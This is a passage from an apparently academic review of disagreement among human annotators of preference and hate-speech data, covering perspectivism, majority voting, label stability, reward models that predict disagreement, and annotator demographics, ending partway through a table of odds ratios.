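*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect labels from many people and then combine them into one, for example by a weighted vote, while strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training or testing. If seven people in ten find a post offensive, a weak perspectivist labels it "offensive", but a strong perspectivist can train a model to predict that 70% of people find it offensive.

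Weak perspectivism offers minorities little protection. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) lists Dawid and Skene's model among weak perspectivism's typical methods, and that model gave Dan's careful labels no weight. The paper recommends weak perspectivism for factual tasks, where the strong form may present noise as a point of view. It recommends strong perspectivism for evaluative tasks, such as judging the tone of a political image, because the weak form favours whichever group dominates the annotator pool.

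Cabitza and colleagues give six reasons to keep all the labels. Some things don't fit a single category, the labels that developers discard contain useful information about borderline cases, and a model trained on majority votes presents the majority's opinion as objective advice. With all the labels, developers could also build models that learn typical human errors, perform more robustly and show users how uncertain an answer is. They add that a majority vote may represent hardly anyone who took part. In one study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. This would be a serious problem if the diagnoses were opinions, but it is desirable if they were attempts to find a disease, because a majority can be more accurate than every one of its members when they make mistakes on different images.

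Critics object that many tasks need one decision, as when a moderator has to remove a post or leave it up. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, answer with the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, suggest looking for an output that satisfies both sides. If one annotator wants a reply without discriminatory language and another wants a short one, a chatbot can write a reply that is both. A moderator can't satisfy both sides this way, and although a published dissent may help to change the policy later, it doesn't help the person whose post was removed.

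Another objection is that keeping every label gives undeserved weight to careless and prejudiced ones. Cabitza and colleagues concede that separating subjectivity from error is an open problem. To detect carelessness, Fleisig and colleagues recommend checks that don't penalise dissent, such as asking the same person again or including a few items that nobody could reasonably dispute. Valette points out that working conditions can also produce variation. Annotation is repetitive and badly paid, so some of the disagreement a developer preserves may come from tiredness rather than differing views.

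Valette prefers texts labeled by their own authors, such as reviews with ratings. This suits matters of opinion, because a reviewer is the best authority on whether she liked a film. The StackOverflow votes that Huang and colleagues used are similar, since they come from people using the site rather than paid annotators. But few users carefully compare two chatbot replies without being asked.

Prejudice is harder to deal with, because a prejudiced annotator can be attentive and consistent. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "bias" that developers often confuse: distance from the average label, and prejudice against a group. Someone from a targeted community may recognise an insult that other annotators miss. Her label is then far from the average, even though any prejudice is in the average. This is a good reason not to dismiss dissenters as biased, but it doesn't justify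 accepting every dissenting label, because a prejudiced annotator among fair-minded ones is also far from the average.

Someone therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators might reasonably label "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". For hate speech, this decision is a moral one, and they criticise perspectivist researchers for often leaving it unstated.

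### Variation as an end in itself

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposes the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, and reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right. In Plank's view, assuming a single truth makes sense when people largely agree, for instance on the capital of Italy. Agreement is an imperfect guide, though, since most of the students Romney and colleagues tested agreed on a false statement about the star of *Spartacus*. Plank also acknowledges that researchers have largely overlooked how to tell errors from variation.

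Much of Plank's case for keeping variation is that it contains information that could improve models. Self-training challenges this argument, because if a model scores higher after its developer removes the variation, the developer can reply that the variation wasn't useful.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank argue that developers should preserve disagreement even when this costs money and doesn't improve accuracy. Researchers first saw variation as noise and then as a signal, they say, and should now see it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. Their reasoning is that preference datasets exist to record which answers people think are better, and people legitimately differ because they weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently. Models trained on the data then influence the decisions and political beliefs of a great many users. The argument rests on a moral premise about whom a widely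 used system should represent, so a benchmark result cannot refute it.

However, variation is an odd thing to value for its own sake, since a badly worded question would produce more of it. Xu and colleagues exclude errors by definition, which suggests that they really value the fair representation of people. That is easier to defend, but it makes keeping the labels worthwhile only if the annotators represent other people. About twenty workers had at one stage supplied most of Anthropic's early dataset, and preserving every difference between them would still leave out most kinds of user. Xu and colleagues accept this and recommend recruiting annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, with quotas for different parts of the population.

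Quotas illustrate a more general objection, that a developer who keeps every label instead of aggregating them still has to decide whom to recruit, how much weight to give each group and what the model should say. Even if each user gets a personalised model, the developer must decide when to personalise. Fleisig and colleagues, for example, approve of pitching a scientific explanation at a student's level but not of confirming misinformation that a user already believes.

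The objection is correct, but keeping individual labels is less risky than keeping only the majority vote. A developer who keeps all four labels for a pair can take a majority vote today and weight the labels differently next year, which she can't do if she saved only the majority vote. Buying four labels per pair leaves money for fewer pairs. That is a strong reason to collect single labels for arithmetic, but a weaker one for poems, where the extra labels contain information about readers that more pairs would not replace.

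### Stated rules and personal views

Whether a dissenting label is a mistake depends partly on what the developer asked for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive tasks, in which annotators apply a stated rule whatever they think of it, from descriptive tasks, in which they report their own views. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

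Suppose a post reads, "Landlords are parasites, every last one of them." Four annotators label it "not hateful" and a fifth, Farah, labels it "hateful".

In the prescriptive version, the guidelines define a hateful post as one that abuses people for their race, sex, religion or disability. This post abuses people for being landlords, which is not on the list. Farah's label is therefore an error, whether she clicked the wrong button, forgot the list or thinks the list should be longer. Even if four annotators had chosen "hateful" and only one "not hateful", the one would have been right.

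In the descriptive version, the developer asks whether the annotator personally finds the post hateful. Farah does and the other four don't, but all five labels are correct because each is about a different person's feelings. If self-training changed Farah's label to match the others, it would correct a mistake in the prescriptive dataset but make her label false in the descriptive one.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They took 200 Twitter posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers to three groups of 20.

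| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|
| Report your own view | 73.9% |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% |
| Apply a two-part definition of hate speech | 72.5% |

Workers were assigned to groups at random, so those given detailed guidelines probably held views as varied as the others'. They agreed more because they weren't asked for their views. Asking for an objective judgment isn't enough to produce this agreement, since workers given only a short definition disagreed as much as those reporting their feelings, and largely about the same posts.

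Many preference datasets resemble the short-definition group. Bai and colleagues left "helpful" largely undefined, so their data reflect neither one rule applied consistently nor a deliberate survey of opinion. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground because the data do not clearly serve either purpose.

A developer can't always fix such data by applying a rule afterwards. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and others in which annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than that it had the features the code prohibited. People seem to consider the consequences when their label amounts to an accusation.

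High agreement shows that annotators followed the guidelines, but the guidelines may still be bad. Aroyo and Welty cite a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". One dataset's official guidelines required annotators to mark Lewinsky as located in the capital, although on a natural reading she had left it. More detailed rules can produce agreement on a label that annotators think is wrong.

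Rules also give developers a lot of power. Whether disagreement is legitimate depends on the task's own standard, so a developer can make any dissent illegitimate by writing a rule against it. Farah's label is wrong under the policy, but she may be right that the policy should protect more groups. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in written guidelines because people can read them and object. A majority vote can also overrule Farah, but it gives her no stated reason to challenge.

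### From "people disagree" to "there is no right answer"

A systematic review by Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) describes the usual idea of ground truth as resting on a "positivistic fallacy" that treats disagreement as technical noise. Even if disagreement is often more than noise, there can still be a right answer. San Francisco gets less rain than Boston, for example, even though people disagree about it. In a study cited by Cabitza and colleagues, clinicians identifying Parkinson's disease disagreed on more than half of the cases, although some of the patients had the disease and others did not. Group discussion did not fully resolve the disagreement.

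*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) begins with the choices people make when they build a dataset. One group trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. After they merged the types into five, a new model reached 92%. Neither set of categories is correct in itself, and the better one depends on what a mission needs to know. Similarly, the makers of a well-known mushroom dataset chose to put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class.

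These cases show that reference labels depend on decisions that users of the data may never hear about. Labels can still be wrong, however. Once a mission planner has chosen five types of terrain, calling a sand dune bedrock is a mistake. A mushroom of unknown edibility is either safe to eat or not, even if it is labeled "poisonous" as a sensible precaution. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several sets of reference labels and comparing the results, which would show how much a model's score depends on labeling decisions.

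Before concluding from disagreement that a question has no single right answer, a perspectivist has to rule out other explanations. The annotators must have understood the question in the same way, had the information they needed and been willing to give the same answers again. The question must also allow both answers. The question about the poems clearly does, because it is about which one the reader prefers, and it would even if every reader chose the same poem. For moral questions, lasting disagreement between informed people is some evidence that there is no single right answer, but we would equally expect such disagreement if the answer existed and were hard to find.

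### From "a majority exists" to "the majority is right"

The best-known defence of majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. In its simplest form, a group votes between two options, and the theorem assumes that

1. one of the options is correct;
2. each voter has the same chance of choosing it, and that chance is above 50%;
3. the voters' mistakes are independent of one another;
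4. each voter chooses the option that she believes is correct.

Suppose an odd number of people vote independently between two answers, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. The effect reverses if each voter's chance is below 50%.

| Number of voters | Each voter is right 60% of the time | Each voter is right 40% of the time |
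|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem assumes that a correct option exists, so it cannot prove that one does. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, recalls a competition to guess an ox's weight, in which the average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The guesses were averaged rather than counted as votes, but the example illustrates the same point because the organisers could weigh the ox. Nobody can check in the same way whether a sentence expresses gratitude or approval.

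The assumption about competence often holds on factual questions, but not always. Cabitza and colleagues point to cases so complex that most annotators get them wrong and the real experts are a minority. Hiring more annotators of the same kind would then make the majority vote worse. Cabitza and colleagues still see a use for majorities, and suggest choosing the number of annotators based on their estimated accuracy. That estimate has to come from items with known answers.

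Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because people learn from the same sources and are misled by the same things. Suppose 80% of the questions in a dataset are ordinary and 20% are misleading, and each annotator is right 70% of the time on the ordinary ones and 40% of the time on the misleading ones. Each annotator is then right on 64% of the questions overall. If their mistakes were independent, a very large panel would be right almost every time. Instead, it would get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, for an accuracy of about 80%.

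The same problem limits votes among a model's own outputs. Liang and colleagues had one model judge each pair eight times, so the judgments were not independent. A vote among them can remove random variation, but an error that the model makes consistently will appear in most of the judgments and decide the result.

Workers may also give labels that don't reflect their own judgment. If a project pays or keeps them based on how often they agree with others, they have a reason to guess what others will choose. The labels then look more consistent, but each one gives the developer less information about the item.

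Even when a question has no right answer, a developer may have reason to follow the majority. Voting is a familiar way to settle disagreements, and a company may want to please as many users as possible. Both reasons depend on who votes. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing site, are younger and more often white than the general population, so their majority may not match the users' majority. They also point out that a model's decisions don't affect everyone equally. If three annotators see nothing wrong with a post and two members of the group it mocks find it hateful, a simple vote gives all five equal weight, even though the post affects only those two.

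## Why annotators disagree: mistakes, unstable answers and stable differences

How much a developer loses by discarding minority labels depends on how many of those labels were mistakes. Researchers have tried to estimate this by reading the items that annotators disagreed on, having annotators review their own labels, and asking the same person the same question twice. Their results differ, partly because an answer can be unstable without being a mistake.

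### Ten causes of divided preferences

The fullest evidence on preference data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who analysed MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of replies. They could choose one or call a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different replies and at least one preference was significant.

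By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides for 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Zhang and colleagues then read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement.

| Cause | What people disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
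| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to be | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too risky to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task the model may not manage | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
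| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A false or broken reply | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Some MultiPref prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, which probably explains why disputes over safety and the wording of refusals appear only in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of it.

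The "errors" row covers mistakes in the replies, such as a false claim, not mistakes by annotators. One annotator may miss the false claim, while another may notice it and still find the reply more useful. The table has no row for inattention because nobody could identify a misclick by reading the pair of replies.

Zhang and colleagues coded only pairs that annotators disagreed on, so their 38% measures how often length could explain a disagreement, not how often it did. A coder who knows that people disagreed and sees one long reply and one short one will naturally name length as the cause, but replies often differ in length when everyone agrees, too.

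The coders also disagreed somewhat with one another. Three of the researchers independently coded 50 further pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as a match, their Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets gave 0.68 and 0.62. These coders had developed the list of causes themselves, so outsiders might agree less.

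### Reward models on divided pairs

Whatever the causes, a reward model should ideally show less confidence on a pair that divides people. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One version, trained on HelpSteer2 scores combined across annotators, predicted the helpfulness score of each reply. Its predictions for the two replies differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on which was better, and by 1.22 when they were divided. When there were significant preferences on both sides, the gap was 1.34. If used for training, this model would reward an assistant almost as much for taking a side on a divided pair as for giving the reply that annotators agreed was better.

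Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual label in MultiPref, rather than on majority votes, did not help them identify the pairs that divided annotators. It lowered the average probability of the preferred reply on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%. Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap between the two replies' scores as a sign of division, and measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen strongly divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing would score 50%. The Bradley–Terry model scored 46% when trained on majority votes and 44% when trained on all the labels. One difficulty is that a small gap can also mean that people agree the replies are equally good.

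Their alternative predicts a distribution for each reply instead of a single score. The model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much people's opinions of the reply vary. The gap between the two replies then has its own mean and spread:

mean = μ_A − μ_B, variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The correlation ρ accounts for a person's tendency to judge two similar replies alike. Zhang and colleagues treated a gap between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. They trained the model to match the share of annotators who gave each answer.

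Suppose the mean gap is 1 in favour of A. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of annotators will prefer A and almost none will prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 60% for A, 23% for B and 17% for a tie. A model with one score per reply would make the same prediction for both pairs.

The distributional model scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2 at identifying pairs that divided annotators, and it predicted individual preferences as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model. Another version, which predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2 but predicted individual preferences slightly less accurately.

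A model can predict from the text which pairs will divide annotators, which is some evidence that disagreement isn't just random misclicks. If misclicks were equally likely on every pair, the text wouldn't help predict them. But people may also slip more often on long or difficult replies, and a model could learn to predict that. A large standard deviation shows that labels vary, but not whether the cause is taste or carelessness.

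Language models used as judges are no better at recognising when annotators disagree. With a widely used evaluation prompt, a judge named a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed, although on HelpSteer2 the figures were 57% and 65%. When one reply complied with a disputed request and the other refused, the judge favoured the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A self-training method that takes its pseudo-labels from such verdicts would carry this tendency into its training data.

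### Labels with no preference behind them

Zhang and colleagues assume that an annotator who chooses a reply prefers it. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often untrue and sort annotators' responses into four types.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the question but has to answer it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. In one exchange in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, the user said "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The same annotator scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

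A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One annotator gave the same chatbot answer 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer was neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it could seem either balanced or evasive.

A measurement artifact comes from the task itself or from a misunderstanding of it. When a chatbot only repeated the user's message, one annotator scored the response 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, probably without reading it carefully when they gave it 47. A genuine preference is a real attitude, which people usually express consistently over time and across different wordings.

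Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each type differently. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, repair tasks that produce artifacts, and find better ways to ask about constructed preferences. They would use methods that preserve disagreement only for genuine preferences.

To tell the types apart, they propose checking whether a person gives the same answer at different times and when the wording or the order of the options changes. On a 100-point scale, they generally count scores within 15 points of each other as the same. They also suggest checking whether a person's answers to related questions fit together. None of these checks detects people who understand the question differently. For example, if one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both will pass because each is consistent.

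In PRISM, researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent answers. The classification also relies on their view of what people could care about. For example, they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about them.

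The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful prompts are. A researcher picked three pairs of prompts that seemed to make the same request in different words. In 17% of 281 comparisons, an annotator rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. The rate was highest, at 24%, for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one annotator rated 100 and 0.

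But the average ratings of the two reactor prompts also differed, at 80 and 65, and independent mistakes would be unlikely to produce such a gap. Either the wording swayed many people in the same direction, or they saw a difference that the researcher had not. For example, one prompt is about ignoring alarms, while the other is about maximising power.

### When removing unstable labels changes the answer

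Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer leaves out inconsistent annotators. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They then divided this by the variance of an equal number of that person's ratings, drawn at random. A ratio of 1 means a person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than their ratings of randomly chosen prompts.

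The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13 that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as the shift from filtering.

They report that filtering flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts when panels had only five people. Their detailed results show 17 changed verdicts with panels from the consistent half and 11 with panels from the inconsistent half. Some of these changes may therefore have occurred because a five-person vote is easily flipped, whoever is on the panel.

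The result doesn't fully fit either explanation of a higher self-training score. If the discarded labels were unstable, removing them did not erase a settled minority view. But the labels leaned towards leniency, whereas noise that was equally likely to raise or lower a rating would largely cancel out in an average. Removing them therefore gives a developer a stricter standard of harm as well as more consistent data.

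The leniency may not reflect anyone's opinion. A person who clicks at random on a 100-point scale averages about 50, so if careful annotators average 70, random clicking pulls the mean down. In response to the suggestion that annotators are careless, Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. That makes random clicking less likely, though people can pass a few checks and still lose concentration.

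The measure may also count careful annotators as inconsistent. An annotator who gives a mild prompt about animal cruelty 30 points and a graphic one 95 has high variance within that theme, while one who gives every such prompt 95 has none. The first annotator may be drawing a sensible distinction, and if so, removing "inconsistent" annotators would remove some of those who distinguish most carefully between prompts.

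### Letting annotators reject their own labels

Annotators can judge their own mistakes better than a researcher who sees only their labels. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to separate errors from valid variation in natural language inference (NLI). NLI is the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither.

Four annotators labelled 500 items, giving an item more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. This included their own explanations. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation for it.

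One text says that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement to be judged against it says that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator first called this a contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars. She later rejected her explanation, presumably because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, so a label that was an error by her own standard was a valid reading by theirs.

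Before the review, the 500 items had 878 different labels between them. The annotators' rejections of their own labels removed 129 of these (15%). Keeping only labels with an explanation that most of the other annotators accepted instead removed 236 (27%). Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 under the first criterion and to 0.69 under the second.

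Much of the variation remained after annotators rejected their own errors. The items began with 378 labels beyond one per item, and at least 249 of these extra labels were left. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had deliberately drawn the items from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so 15% is not an error rate for ordinary data.

Annotators may also reject a label that wasn't a mistake. After reading three explanations for a different label, an annotator may give up a reading that she could have defended. Hiding the names reduces social pressure but doesn't remove the influence of the arguments.

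The dataset also shows that rarity is a poor sign of error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had given them. Among the 100 rarest, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. The annotators therefore still stood by most of the labels that a rule against rare answers would have discarded.

A model's confidence was a weaker guide to which labels were errors. Of the 100 labels given the lowest probability by a small language model trained on the data, about 24 were errors, compared with 46 of the 100 ranked most suspicious by GPT-4, which also had the explanations as input. Most of the labels the small model ranked lowest were ones that someone could justify, though it had only 500 items to learn from and might do better with a larger dataset.

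### Differences between people or difficult items

Chew, Eckman and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) to see whether disagreement came from difficult items or from lasting differences between annotators. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more across items than across annotators. When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, error rates varied widely across annotators and hardly at all across items. Annotators also rejected their own labels less often on ambiguous items, which suggests that many held a definite reading where others disagreed.

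Chew and colleagues then analysed who accepted whose explanations. They concluded that stable differences between annotators describe the task better than a single shared truth does. But the largest component was how readily each judge accepted explanations in general, and judges can differ in this even when they understand a sentence in the same way.

Some people consistently accept each other's explanations more than their general strictness predicts, which is a better sign of different interpretations. This pattern accounted for only about a tenth of the variation that the analysis assigned to judges, items, labellers and pairings. Chew and colleagues caution that even this pattern could come from a shared shortcut or unequal expertise. The estimates are also uncertain because there were only four annotators.

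Other work on the same task supports the view that people often hold definite but different readings. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for an item but chose only one in 83% of their responses. If most disagreement came from annotators being unsure, they would probably have chosen several labels more often.

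In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) compared annotators' explanations with a list of causes of disagreement that linguists had compiled by studying the sentences. The two did not always match, partly because annotators had often judged different parts of the statement. In about 13% of cases, annotators gave the same label for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues assigned causes to preference pairs much as the linguists had, so the annotators themselves might have given other reasons.

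### How often people repeat a choice

People who can defend a label might still not give it again, so testing whether their answers are stable requires repeating the question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare chatbot replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could be chance.

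These people were judging replies to their own questions, so nobody knew better which reply they wanted. Yet they changed about a third of their choices when asked again. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat. If all of them were reversals, the earlier self-agreement arithmetic implies that each person picks the less preferred reply 20% of the time.

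Four people with identical preferences and that rate of reversal would disagree on 59% of pairs, more than the 39% in MultiPref. A plausible amount of instability could therefore explain the MultiPref disagreements, though the comparison doesn't show that it does, since the studies used different questions and different rules for ties. Zhang and colleagues' list of causes can't rule instability out, because a person torn between brevity and detail may choose differently on different days, and a coder would still be right to name length as the cause.

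More descriptive questions may produce steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two replies were. They rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the replies in reverse order. In 24 repeated judgments, they gave the same rating for overall similarity 16 times, for form 18 times and for meaning 19 times. No rating moved by more than one point. An exact match is harder on a five-point scale than on a two-point one, so these answers were steadier than a comparison with the 68% may suggest.

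Studies of moral judgment have repeated questions over longer periods. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The same people answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and only the order of presentation changed. The researchers warn that unstable answers could lead a developer to build a system that does not match the judgments of the people it learned from.

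A changed moral answer isn't necessarily a mistake. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also repeated scenarios across sessions and modelled how each participant made decisions. Some participants considered fewer factors over time, and their answers changed because their way of deciding had changed. The researchers argue that training should treat different kinds of change differently.

Few datasets include repeated labels from the same annotator. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on language data and found that studies often report how well annotators agree with one another but rarely how well they agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly complain that in widely used preference datasets, the same person seldom rates the same reply twice.

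### Noise in tasks of fact, taste and value

Measuring the share of noise in a preference dataset requires several annotators per pair and repeated labels from each annotator. None of these studies has both for ordinary preference pairs, but their results support different conclusions for different tasks.

On tasks with a right answer, self-review probably underestimates error because annotators don't withdraw labels based on misconceptions they still hold. The 15% of labels that VariErr's annotators withdrew therefore leaves out those errors. The 27% figure from their colleagues' review may include some of them, but it may also include unusual readings that are correct. NLI also depends partly on interpretation, so neither figure transfers to arithmetic, where a developer can check the answers.

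On matters of taste, people would change perhaps a third of their choices when asked again, if the small study of chatbot users is typical. But an unstable choice can still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. Someone with a weak preference also loses little if the model gives her B, whereas people with strong, stable preferences lose more when the model gives them the option they like less.

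Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, which gives a first estimate of how often those losses could occur. The estimate may be too high, because people don't always repeat even strong preferences. It may also be too low, because a panel of four often won't include anyone from a small minority.

When annotators are making value judgments, inconsistent answers are a poor reason to discard their labels. The PluriHarms result suggests that discarding the less consistent annotators can change the standard a model learns, and the results from repeated moral scenarios suggest that some people change their answers because they have changed how they decide. A developer can't tell from the labels alone which of these people's answers are more considered. It may be the first ones, if people weigh fewer factors as they tire of the task,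 or the last ones, if they have learned something from the earlier scenarios.

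## How much annotators' demographics explain

Some disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, so researchers have checked whether it follows annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, education or politics. The evidence doesn't show that demographics explain enough disagreement for one label per group to represent everybody. It also doesn't show that the disagreement they leave unexplained is noise that self-training could safely remove.

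### Who labelled the early preference data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. About half of the respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as White. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and about nine in ten had a university degree.

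OpenAI also screened candidates for agreement with its own researchers, with a loose threshold of 75% for flagging sensitive text and comparing answers, so the contractors who passed may have varied less in opinion than in nationality. Even so, they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Other annotator pools had similar limits. Bai and colleagues relied heavily on about 30 selected workers at Anthropic. In OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the 21 annotators surveyed were more likely to be White and American. Only 4% of the American crowdworkers who judged safety for Google's chatbot *LaMDA* (2022) were 65 or older, and Google's researchers warned that their workers might not reflect the chatbot's future users.

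Annotator pools as small as the 19 people in OpenAI's survey cannot show how demographic groups differ. Two of the 19 were Black, so no analysis could separate the views of Black annotators in general from the habits of those two people.

### Differences between groups

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is large enough to compare groups of annotators. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 replies. Each score links to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants also wrote a short "constitution" describing how they wanted AI to behave. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that the British and American samples, of 300 people each, match the census for age, gender and ethnicity. Because participants wrote their own messages, they mostly scored different replies, so a gap between two groups' scores could reflect what they talked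 about as well as how they judged the replies.

*Whose Preferences?* (Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by having many people judge the same items. In the study, 1,000 crowdworkers saw pairs of often toxic comments that made the same point about different groups, such as Catholics in one comment and women in the other. The workers decided whether a moderator could fairly delete one comment and keep the other. Each worker judged 20 of the 1,500 pairs, and at least ten workers judged each pair.

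The results are odds ratios, which are one group's odds of giving an answer divided by another group's. The odds are the probability of giving that answer divided by the probability of not giving it, so a ratio of 1 means that the two groups have the same odds.

| Groups compared | Odds ratio for accepting unequal treatment | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| No high school education, against a bachelor's degree | 0.56 | Yes |
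| High school education, against a bachelor's degree | 0.79 | Yes |
| Political independents, against Democrats | 0.81 | Yes |
| Aged 38 or older, against younger | 0.85 | Yes |
| White, against non-White | 0.94 | No |
| LGBTQ+, against others | 0.94 | No |
| Men, against women | 1.01 | No |
| Republicans, against Democrats | 1.10 | No |

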